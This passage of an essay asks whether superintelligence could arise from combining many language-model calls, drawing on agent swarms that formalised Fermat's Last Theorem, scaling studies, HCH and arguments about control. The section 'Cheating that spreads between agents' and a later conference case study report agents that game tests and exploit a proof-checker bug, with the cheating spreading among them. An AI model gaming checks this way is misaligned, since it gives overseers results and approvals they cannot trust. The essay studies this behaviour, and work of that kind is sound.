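In the early attempts, agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Those attempts supplied only about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof. The project succeeded after the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform that the Columbia University research group DAPLab (2026) helped build. Prove2Me keeps a graph of every statement and the smaller statements it depends on, so an agent can look up which statements are ready to prove. It also puts each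 proof in its own file, which keeps agents from overwriting one another's work. Anthropic credits the platform for the turnaround and doesn't mention a change of model, so this is good evidence that the scaffold can determine whether a large group of agents succeeds.

A newer model did not need the platform. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which a lead agent and 999 helpers worked without a researcher steering them. They had only general tools, such as a shared database and Git, which programmers use to merge their changes. They used a third as many output tokens as the first team and wrote a proof a seventh as long.

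The lead agent spent the first ten minutes creating database tables for tasks, plans, notes and finished work, according to *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). It first gave each statement to a group of 16 or 17 agents. After about half an hour, it shelved 47 statements that the agents considered too hard for the time available and moved nearly all of them to ten others, which they proved in about 70 minutes. The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relies on. One agent had estimated the chance of finishing it at below 1%. The lead eventually assigned about 750 agents to it, and they broke it into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep. They finished 28.4 hours into the run, and Lean confirmed the full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem 18 minutes later.

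The second team was about nine times as fast as the first, but the comparison isn't fair because the second team had a better model and started with 47 lemmas from the first run and 60 statements that marked out the route. People or earlier agents had therefore already done some of the work of splitting up the problem, which is what makes a large team useful.

Other formalisation projects also started with human planning. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a team of engineers and mathematicians who prepared for months, redesigned their workflow and restarted with about 90 milestones. AI subscriptions and rented servers cost about $25,000. Axiom Math's formalisation of the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries, covered about 15,000 pages of human argument. According to the company's *Formalizing the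 Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), its staff directed the agents, and the work exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

Axiom gave its agents more freedom on the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry. According to Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, they turned about 7,654 pages into 16 million lines of checked code and found many of the tasks themselves within a loose hierarchy. A job doesn't always need a huge team. Agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions formalised Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days.

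### Where new ideas came from

The other two results in the table required new mathematics, and neither account centres on a huge team. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the puzzle of setting many on/off switches to satisfy a list of rules, each involving up to three switches. With 100 switches there are about 10^30 settings. The hypothesis held that every method of solving the puzzle needs time that grows exponentially with the number of switches. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* explains that OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that, and which also counts the solutions exactly. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker limit on the running time than the written paper but still refutes the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*.

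Anthropic's model reached a nearly identical proof on the same day, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic attributes the core algorithm to an internal Claude model that had no human input. Two rival companies would be unlikely to find the idea at the same time if it depended on one clever way of organising agents. More likely, both models had recently become good enough to find it, perhaps by building on the same recent results. Crediting a model with the idea doesn't rule out that it took a great many calls to that model.

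OpenAI had released a batch of results ten days earlier. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, a single model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from one prompt each, and used an average of three hours of computing per solution found. The release contained 722 manuscripts and covered 90 of the 500 problems ranked most important in mathematics on one list. The model was presumably the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof. If so, a good enough model could solve many hard problems with a modest amount of computing, although it didn't solve most of the 4,000.

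Levent Alpöge and the language model Claude worked together to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. In his announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and then finding the right full setting to try them in. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

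Mathematicians had long known how to prove a similar result about functions. The proof uses the number of times a function is zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. One of Claude's contributions was to suggest imitating it with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, with √X of them for a sum of X terms, or a thousand for a sum of a million terms.

Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge directed the search for about six weeks and that the finished proof fills 175,187 files. Calling this a collaboration between one man and Claude leaves open how many calls or agents did Claude's share of the work. His timeline starts with OpenAI's release of 6 October, so a rival company's model contributed to the starting point. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that the Oxford mathematician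 Jonathan Keating found that OpenAI's proof of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis mostly combined ideas people had already toyed with. The full proof struck him at first glance as completely different.

Lean checks whether a proof follows from its assumptions, but not whether the theorem proved is the intended one. Volunteers and specialists therefore had to confirm that Alpöge's statement matched the Riemann hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed the match, and the proof was certified within a day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). James Maynard, another Oxford mathematician, told reporters that no human yet fully understood the proof.

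### More calls or a better model

Researchers have to give one agent and a team the same budget to measure the effect of adding agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025) did this for 180 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with standardized tools and token limits. It compared a single agent with teams whose members worked independently, reported to a lead agent, talked among themselves or mixed these approaches.

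Whether a team of agents did better than a single agent depended on the type of task. On financial analysis, which splits into separate lines of research, a team with a lead agent scored 80.9% higher in relative terms, so a score of 35% would become about 63%. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the previous one, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could succeed about 45% of the time.

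A team of agents can do worse than a single agent when both have the same token limit. Suppose a problem needs 50,000 tokens of continuous reasoning and the limit is 100,000. A single agent has enough to finish. If five agents share the limit and use 30% of it on messages, each has only 14,000 tokens for reasoning, so none can finish. The models in the study dated from 2025 and had little training in teamwork, so the losses may well be smaller now, but even with better teamwork, agents can't work in parallel on steps that depend on each other.

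More calls help most when a task consists of small steps that agents can check or vote on. The clearest case is MAKER, the system that Meyerson and colleagues used to solve a million-move Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) contrasts it with reasoning models that attempted the whole puzzle alone and failed completely beyond about eight discs, which need only 255 moves. MAKER's structure clearly explains its success, though the researchers had also supplied the strategy.

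In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues also improved results by using repeated attempts. Their model solved 15.9% of a set of real software problems with one attempt at each, and 56% at least once with 250 attempts. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt at each. The problems came with tests, which picked out the right attempts.

For very hard problems with a reliable verifier, making each call more likely to succeed helps about as much as increasing the number of calls by the same factor. If each attempt has a one in a million chance of finding a proof, 10,000 independent attempts together have about a 1% chance. Making each attempt a hundred times likelier to succeed raises that to 63%, and so does making a hundred times as many attempts. But more attempts won't help if the model's chance is practically zero, and a company often can't tell a chance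 of one in a million from one in a trillion until it has paid for the attempts.

Several projects seem to have crossed that line by changing the model. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but found a new result about the zeta function. Three months later, a newer Claude helped prove the hypothesis, although by then Alpöge was guiding the search and OpenAI's October results were available.

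In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. Earlier Claude models had barely managed a working compiler, and Claude Opus 4.5 had produced one that passed large sets of tests but couldn't compile big real projects. With Opus 4.6, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux operating system, for about $20,000.

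Companies also combine models to save money, and those figures suggest that the quality of the model matters most at a few points in a job. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* describes two ways of pairing the expensive Claude Fable 5 with the cheaper Sonnet 5:

| Arrangement | Share of Fable 5's solo performance | Share of its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 works and asks Fable 5 for advice, about once per task | 92% | 63% |
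| Fable 5 plans and Sonnet 5 agents carry out the plan | 96% | 46% |

The first row comes from a test of software engineering and the second from a test of web research. Neither combination beat the stronger model working alone, but both came close while calling it far less often. A company could spend what it saved on extra attempts, and for some tasks it would probably get better results for the same money.

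Neither half of the question has a single answer. The early Fermat attempts failed because they lacked organisation, but the October results needed very little of it. For new ideas in mathematics, a better model seems to matter more than more agents. The number of agents matters much more for enormous jobs that people already know how to divide, mainly because many agents can do years of work in days.

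### When extra agents slow the work down

Even a perfectly organised team can't speed up work that has to happen in order. If a share s of a job is strictly sequential and n agents divide the rest, then:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the job is sequential, no team can do it more than ten times as fast as one agent. Coordination lowers this limit further, because someone has to read each agent's messages and merge its work. The last column of the table assumes that each agent adds 0.01% of the time one agent would need to do the whole job alone.

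| Agents | Speed-up without coordination costs | Speed-up with coordination costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 times | 5.2 times |
| 100 | 9.2 times | 8.4 times |
| 1,000 | 9.9 times | 5.0 times |
| 10,000 | 10.0 times | 0.9 times |

With these invented costs, ten thousand agents are slower than one. Real systems avoid this by limiting how many others each agent has to deal with, as Prove2Me did with separate files.

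Carlini's compiler team ran into the first problem. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling Linux was a single large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, making no more progress than one agent would have. Carlini got around this by having GCC, an existing compiler, handle most of the files and giving the new compiler the rest, selected at random. Different agents then met different bugs and could work in parallel again.

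The software company Cursor ran into the second. Its earlier swarm of coding agents made about 1,000 changes an hour and used one agent to resolve conflicts between them, which created more bottlenecks than it removed. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that the company asked an old and a new swarm to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The old swarm got bogged down in conflicts. The new one passed every test with each combination of models that Cursor tried, which again suggests that the improvement came from how the agents were organised.

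This took a lot of engineering. The new swarm could make 1,000 changes a second, too many for Git, so Cursor built a replacement. Two planning agents sometimes unknowingly built the same feature in different places and ways, so Cursor had agents record their decisions in shared documents. Cursor also found that reviewers together caught more faults when each had different information, such as the worker's full transcript or only the finished code.

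Hardware can also limit how many agents run at once. Before the second Fermat run, Anthropic tried running 100 agents on one shared machine and had to stop or restart more than half of those runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

### Tasks without a quick check

Much of what people would want from a superintelligence has no check as reliable as Lean or a good test suite. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Even in its October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, all from a group that had no Lean proofs.

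Research judgement is a good test of this, because scientists must choose projects long before they see the results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured it by having models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would get 50%, and the margin of error on 92 pairs is about ten percentage points, so even the best model may have had little skill.

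Newer models didn't improve on this. When Sarah Wang reran the test for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), two models scored near chance and one scored below it. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same month. Experts can be wrong about which proposal is better, so a low score might partly reflect disagreement with the field rather than bad judgement, but nobody has an independent way to show that the models were right.

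More calls help little when every copy of a model makes the same mistake, because a vote can't correct it. A system with ten thousand agents could pursue ten thousand research ideas at once and still be bad at choosing which to fund. It could test them all if each experiment were quick and needed few resources, but testing ten thousand drugs would require clinical trials that each take years and need their own patients.

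### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents also learn bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task properly, for example by changing a program to pass a test it should fail. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

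Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to stop an agent from cheating, and agents that picked up the habit went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The experiments deliberately tempted agents to cheat, so these rates don't measure how often an ordinary team cheats.

A reliable agent can become unreliable when it joins a team. Suppose a company tests one agent, finds that it cheats 2% of the time, and gives ten of them a program to review. If they cheated independently, all ten would almost never cheat at once. But if each can see the others' reviews, one agent that takes a shortcut could lead the other nine to do the same, and the company could receive ten matching approvals.

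A check outside the team limits the damage. In the second Fermat run, agents could write anything in their notes, but a separate grader tested every proof with Lean before it counted. If an agent had imitated a teammate's false proof, the grader would have rejected that one too. For a market forecast or a safety assessment, the only graders are usually other agents or a busy person.

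## Whether a combination can do what none of its parts can

A thousand agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, which no single one of them could have done in that time. Someone who holds the composition claim can accept this and say that the team was only faster. People rarely write out the reasoning behind the claim, but it seems to run like this:

1. A superintelligence would consist of many language-model calls.
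2. Each call is at most as clever as a clever person.
3. A whole has no ability that all its parts lack.
4. So a superintelligence would be nothing new.

If steps 2 and 3 were both true, no combination of calls could be far more capable than people, so none would count as a superintelligence under any of the usual definitions. This contradicts step 1. A critic could weaken step 3 to "a combination only does more of the same, faster", but that would still allow at least two of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, speed and collective.

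### Another kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, rejects step 1. He thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, no matter how much companies train them or add scaffolding, and that it will come from an AI that learns more like a brain does.

His main evidence is the human cortex. He describes it as more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units that start out random. The same design, without modification, invented farming, computers and rockets. Language models, he argues, get nearly all their power from imitating what people wrote. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no sign language to copy created one with its own grammar, and Byrnes doubts that a language model trained on no grammatical text would do anything similar. (Simpler systems have managed a little of this. In a 2017 experiment by Igor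 Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, artificial agents that had to cooperate, and started with no language, developed their own signals and combined them in consistent ways.)

If Byrnes is right, a superintelligence would look almost nothing like ten thousand agents in a data centre. He guesses that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a system to human level, and that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research.

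Byrnes made this case in 2025, when he also expected language models to remain research aids like search engines and programming software. He used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that stays unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, so his forecast has held up badly. But his standard for general intelligence was an AI that founds a company without human help and grows it to a billion dollars a year in revenue. Proving theorems that a computer can check is weak evidence that an AI could do that.

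In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport objects more generally that people who fear superintelligence never explain how anyone would build it. He compares them to a speaker who lectures a bioethics conference on fences for cloned Tyrannosaurs. A reader replied that a talk about fences would be sensible if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaur and disagreed mainly about how soon they would succeed. The same reader thinks that newcomers to AI often assume superintelligence is impossible if language models fall short, when researchers would try something else.

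Newport also wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce anything much more advanced than demos. Agents have since written a compiler that can build Linux and converted half a million lines of Bun's code, so this part of his argument is out of date.

Yudkowsky and Soares's case doesn't depend on whether step 1 is true. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, on their book's website, they say they wrote the book to warn people about superintelligence, whatever produces it. They discuss language models because that approach currently works, and they aren't sure it is the shortest route. An argument that calls can never add up to a superintelligence would therefore not refute their case. But their case is also harder to test, because the failure of any one design is only weak evidence against it.

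### What one call can do keeps changing

Step 2 is already false for some abilities, because a single call can read a book in seconds, which no person can do. A defender would have to restrict the step to something like hard, original thinking. Even that narrower claim would describe only the models of a particular year. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of critics who used to say that language models think in a single pass and can't carry out long chains of reasoning. Today's reasoning models routinely carry out such chains.

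Training can also move an ability from the combination into the part. Genewein and colleagues point to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. It combined a neural network with a search, and improved in a loop:

1. The network suggests promising moves.
2. The search follows many continuations from those moves and usually finds a better one than the network's first guess.
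3. Training adjusts the network so that its first guess is closer to what the search found.
4. The next search starts from better guesses, so it finds better moves still.

After enough rounds, the network alone could produce in one step a move that its predecessor had needed a long search to find. Developers do something similar when they train a language model on the best of its own attempts. Filtering seems to matter a great deal, because there is some evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving or get worse.

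So even if every call today were no cleverer than a human, a combination of calls could help train a model for which step 2 is no longer true.

### Gates, neurons and ants

Step 3 commits the fallacy of composition, which is assuming that whatever is true of the parts is true of the whole. A NAND gate, one of the simplest electronic components, outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. A single gate can't add, but nine of them wired together correctly can add three binary digits, and an engineer can build a computer from enough of them. Similarly, a brain can understand English although none of its neurons can, and an aircraft manufacturer can design an airliner that no employee could design alone.

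Ants show how a group can solve a problem that no member is working on. When two routes lead from a nest to food, ants on the shorter one complete more trips an hour, so more of their scent builds up on it. The scent attracts more ants, and soon most of the colony uses the shorter route, although no ant has compared the two.

The same habit can also kill army ants, because a group that loses the main trail may follow one another's scent in a circle until they die of exhaustion. Each ant is doing what works in a healthy colony. Similarly, 86 billion unconnected neurons aren't a brain, and a few thousand NAND gates wired at random don't add numbers. These examples refute step 3 as a general rule, but they don't show that any particular combination of calls will be able to do something a single call can't.

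A defender might correctly reply that the gates' arrangement explains how they add, so nothing mysterious is involved. The same is true of people. Einstein's brain was only neurons in a suitable arrangement, yet he could do physics that no single neuron could.

### Kasparov against the World

In 1999, Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against a World Team. As Yudkowsky (2013) describes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, more than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and a fifth master advised it. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

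Yudkowsky says the team of thousands played far better than its best individual members could have, but it still lost to Kasparov. He later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online discussions during the game, while the team had no access to Kasparov's thoughts. Yudkowsky accepts that this substantially weakens the evidence, and it is only one game.

Most of the voters were much weaker than Kasparov and couldn't contribute much to the analysis, and they all had to explain their ideas in words. Yudkowsky argues that AIs in their position could have copied their best player's skill to everyone else. One AI could also have studied a position, copied its whole state of mind to a hundred others, and had each of them explore a different variation.

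Five thousand copies of Kasparov, however, would agree on most moves, so a vote among them might be little better than asking one. They would gain more by dividing up the variations to analyze, and how much more would depend on how well someone divided them.

### People consulting copies of themselves

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a thought experiment based on dividing up the thinking. A person has a limited time, say an hour, to answer a hard question, but she can send smaller questions to exact copies of herself. Each copy also has an hour and can consult further copies, who can do the same. Christiano calls this HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

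The number of copies grows quickly. If everyone asks ten questions and there are six levels of copies below the first person, the total is:

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁶ = 1,111,111

The process adds up to more than 500 working years of thought, although nobody thinks for more than an hour. If everyone sent out all ten questions at once, it could finish in about seven hours.

Christiano meant this partly as a guide for training AI. In his *iterated amplification* proposal, a person answers questions with the help of several copies of a model, and the model then learns to give the same answers alone. Copies of the improved model help the person with harder questions, and the process repeats. Genewein and colleagues mention iterated amplification as a possible way to make a system more capable while keeping it aligned, meaning that it still does what people want.

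HCH relies on the *factored cognition* hypothesis, which says that people can split any kind of thinking into small, mostly independent pieces, each of which someone who knows little about the rest can do. If this is true, enough copies of an ordinary mind could answer any question that a much better mind could. The composition claim would then describe the parts correctly, but its conclusion that the whole is nothing special would be false.

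Chess shows why a combination could do what none of its parts can and still not help much. A beginner who knows only the rules can split "What is my best move?" by asking "How good is my position after this?" about each legal move. Copies of the beginner can split those questions in the same way. If there are about 30 legal moves in each position, looking three moves ahead for each side gives 30⁶, or 729 million, final positions to judge. Kasparov considered about two moves a second. He needed so few because he could tell which ones were worth considering, and no number of beginners would acquire that judgement by following this method.

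Some problems are also hard to split without losing the point. Suppose a contract has 200 clauses and somebody wants to know whether it contradicts itself. There are 19,900 pairs of clauses, so she could give each pair to a different copy. Three of the clauses are:

- The seller must deliver by 30 June.
- The buyer must pay at least 30 days before delivery.
- The buyer must not pay before 15 June.

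Any two of these can be satisfied, but not all three. Every copy would correctly report that its pair was compatible, and the contract would still be defective. Checking every group of three would take 1,313,400 copies, and every group of four about 65 million. A good lawyer would notice the problem in minutes by putting all the dates on one timeline. The copies could do that too, but only if one of them came up with the idea.

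Ought, a research non-profit, tested factored cognition on people. In one experiment, programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in relays. Each worked for ten minutes, then left written notes for the stranger who took over. The relays solved some puzzles and failed on others.

In another experiment, each participant judged a single step of a short argument about a film review, without seeing the review or the other steps. The group caught some of the bad arguments, because an argument for a false claim often needed an implausible step. But participants disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, so the method was unreliable even for arguments this short.

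These experiments were small, and giving each volunteer ten minutes is a harsh test of the idea, so it would be unfair to treat the results as a refutation.

The second Fermat team is probably the closest thing to HCH that anyone has run on a large scale. It split its hardest theorem into thousands of nested subtasks. That worked, but the agents shared a database and Lean checked every piece. Copies in the basic version of HCH have no shared database or automatic checker.

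### More minds or better ones

Yudkowsky compares the returns from adding minds with the returns from improving one, and he takes his evidence about improvement from evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he doubts that size explains most of the difference in intelligence. Evolution can enlarge an organ fairly quickly, so if a bigger brain had been enough, our ancestors would probably have become human much sooner.

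He does think that extra brain was worth having. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If more thinking were of little use, evolution would favor using less energy, and brains would shrink. Instead, they grew over millions of years, so better ways of thinking must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may use so much more of it that they spend more in total.

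Yudkowsky admits that we can infer very little from this about how large the returns are. Among living people, brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3, and von Neumann's brain wasn't visibly much larger than average. The argument gives more reason to expect gains from a better-organised mind than from a bigger one.

He thinks adding people brings poor returns, at least in science. The number of scientists rose enormously during the twentieth century, yet in his judgement the world didn't change more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. An extra decade seems to help much more than extra scientists. He mostly blames this on human institutions, along with the years each scientist spends in training and the slowness of speech. Copies of an AI would avoid many of these problems.

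Yudkowsky concedes that the sociology of science isn't his field. Discoveries may instead be getting harder, or may have to come one after another, and in either case AI researchers would have the same trouble. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They point out that if effective computing power keeps growing tenfold a year, it would take only a little over a year to support 18 times as many artificial researchers. The artificial researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

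If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 10,000 people will be about 3.9 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.9. When a group's result is only as good as its best member's, raising everyone's ability by one standard deviation therefore improves the result about as much as enlarging the group from 10,000 to a million. Adding people helps much more, relative to raising ability, when the result is the sum of everyone's work, as in checking invoices or formalising lemmas.

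### When a group becomes an agent

Genewein and colleagues consider groups of AGIs one of four possible routes to superintelligence. A fully automated company might act as a *group agent*, with beliefs and aims that differ from those of its members. The term comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, and a vote among three agents shows how it can happen. They will approve a drug only if it is safe, effective and affordable:

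| Agent | Safe? | Effective? | Affordable? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If three agents vote on each of three questions and the group follows the majority answers, it can approve a drug that every member would reject. Voting this way can be more accurate than relying on one agent. If each agent is right 80% of the time on each question and their errors are independent, one agent gets all three right about 51% of the time, while majority votes get all three right about 72% of the time. But if the agents share a blind spot, the group can reach a confident conclusion that is wrong and that no member believes.

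Designers could organise such a group centrally or through a market in which agents buy and sell services. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AGI chief executive could almost talk to every employee, which would remove some layers of management and the delays that come with them.

On one account, human organisations are intelligent mainly because people can work in parallel and specialise. Copies of one model can easily work in parallel, but it is unclear how much they can gain from specialising through different prompts alone. A developer could go further and train some copies on many lifetimes of simulated experience in one subject, then run as many of those specialists as needed. But the copies would no longer be identical, and some of the gain would come from having better parts.

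This question matters most if individual models stop improving at around the human level. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate by MacAskill and Moorhouse that the number of AIs the world can run might grow 25-fold a year. They think groups of AIs could then become superhuman through scale, even if no member is a genius, and that the main uncertainty is which tasks this would work for.

Rules and institutions also affect what a group can do. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents proved mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread. Some agents then became whistleblowers without being told to. They criticised the cheats, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power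 to punish anyone. The researchers think the same agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to impose sanctions.

### Concepts that nobody has written down

A group might divide its work perfectly and still lack an idea that the problem requires. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, calls this possible limit the *abstraction barrier*. Today's models learn mostly from text, in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as force, gene and inflation. Lerchner hypothesizes that computation alone can recombine these concepts but can't discover fundamentally new ones, because that requires an agent that experiences the world and connects it to symbols.

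Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as a modern one, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

They are probably right, but the example doesn't isolate the barrier. A brilliant person locked in a library in 1650 wouldn't have reached general relativity either, because nobody had yet measured the oddities in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory would fail to explain, and thought alone couldn't supply those measurements. Getting from Newton's *Principia* to general relativity also took 228 years and the work of thousands of people, so a single model is the wrong comparison.

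Genewein and colleagues allow that even if the barrier held every individual model at the human level, a group of them might still reach superintelligence. That seems plausible for work that uses existing concepts. But if no member can form a new concept, it isn't obvious why adding members would help, unless some of them run experiments and learn from the results.

Sharing information easily might even be a handicap for AIs. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep abstractions partly because they can communicate so little of what they think. A physicist who can say only a few words a second has a strong reason to find a short law that covers a thousand observations, while machines that can send each other all the observations have less reason to find one.

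### Models that have read only old texts

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, proposed an easier version of the test in early 2026, according to *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026). An AI would receive all the knowledge available before 1911 and have to produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. By 1911, physicists already had special relativity, the curved geometry Einstein would need, and his idea that free fall cancels the feeling of weight. The remaining step was still one of the hardest in the history of physics, but it took a few years rather than two centuries.

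Researchers can't run the test by telling a current model to forget everything after 1911. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge only indirectly connected to the question. Several groups have therefore trained new models on old text. One of the largest is talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, according to *Introducing talkie*. Its developers used conventional software to transcribe the scanned pages because AI-based software can insert modern facts.

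Even careful developers have to check whether modern text has leaked into a model's training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests TypewriterLM and similar models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. One test measures how well each model predicts descriptions of the events. The descriptions become harder to predict around the model's cutoff date and stay harder afterwards, as they should. In another test, the models answer questions about the events, because a correct answer about something after the cutoff suggests a leak.

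GPT-1900, trained on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, comes closer to testing discovery. Its developer trained it further on physics, then used reinforcement learning to make it reason about observations that contradict nineteenth-century theories, such as radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect. One version scored 0.58 on the developer's physics evaluation, according to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, and a later version did better. But the developer chose the observations and presented them as problems, whereas physicists in 1900 had to work out which of many puzzling results were worth taking seriously.

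Researchers can also mistake a model's memory for insight. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a modern model with 20 billion weights on pairs of rival explanations. The model had to pick the one that reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's relativity did and Lorentz's aether theory did not. It was right 87% of the time when it could see the names, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the researchers disguised them. It still got relativity right every time, because it could recognise the equation. The test covered only five cases and a fairly small model, so it is weak evidence about the models that proved theorems later in 2026.

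*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports that a language model trained on classical Chinese explained Bitcoin in terms of ancient rules for ritual jade, and artificial intelligence in terms of Buddhist wisdom and karma. The model had only old concepts with which to explain new ideas, and its explanations were grammatically flawless but completely wrong. A Qing dynasty scholar who saw the word "Bitcoin" with no other information might have made the same mistake, but he could have asked someone what the word meant.

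Most of these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and there may not be enough old text to train a much larger one well. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests instead that researchers put AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws and see whether the systems can invent simple theories of them. This would avoid leaks, and researchers could test one agent, a thousand copies of it and a better model on the same world. If the systems succeeded there but found no comparable theory of the real world, the reason might be that the theories left to discover in physics are too complicated or impossible to test.

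## What follows for catastrophic risk

The damage an AI system could cause depends on its capabilities, whatever it consists of. A system that shut down every power station in a country would cause the same harm even if it were only ten thousand agents passing text to one another. The claim that superintelligence is many language-model calls combined is still relevant to the narrower questions of whether such a system would have aims of its own and how hard it would be to stop.

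The complaint that "superintelligence" is vague or circular has more effect on the argument for danger than on the danger itself. Someone who rejects the word can still ask whether a particular system could design a pathogen or take control of a power grid. But the complaint does rule out arguments in which people lose to a superintelligence by definition. Anyone arguing for the danger then has to explain how a clever system would gain power over anything.

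### From cleverness to power

A mediocre program with authority to move a bank's money can do more than a brilliant one on a computer with no connections. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes this distinction in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes. They split intelligence into capability and power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings, and they expect people and organisations to keep most of that power. They also call superintelligence incoherent as people usually conceive of it, but their argument about power doesn't depend on that.

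Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes a long series of steps between a better model and its effects on society. A company has to turn the model into a product, users have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws often have to change. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. An AI can't remove these obstacles by redesigning itself, because they lie outside it. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that he expects the big effects, good and bad, to take decades.

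Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that doing so doesn't look especially hard. They do expect accidents and misuse, and their main remedy is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and adapt.

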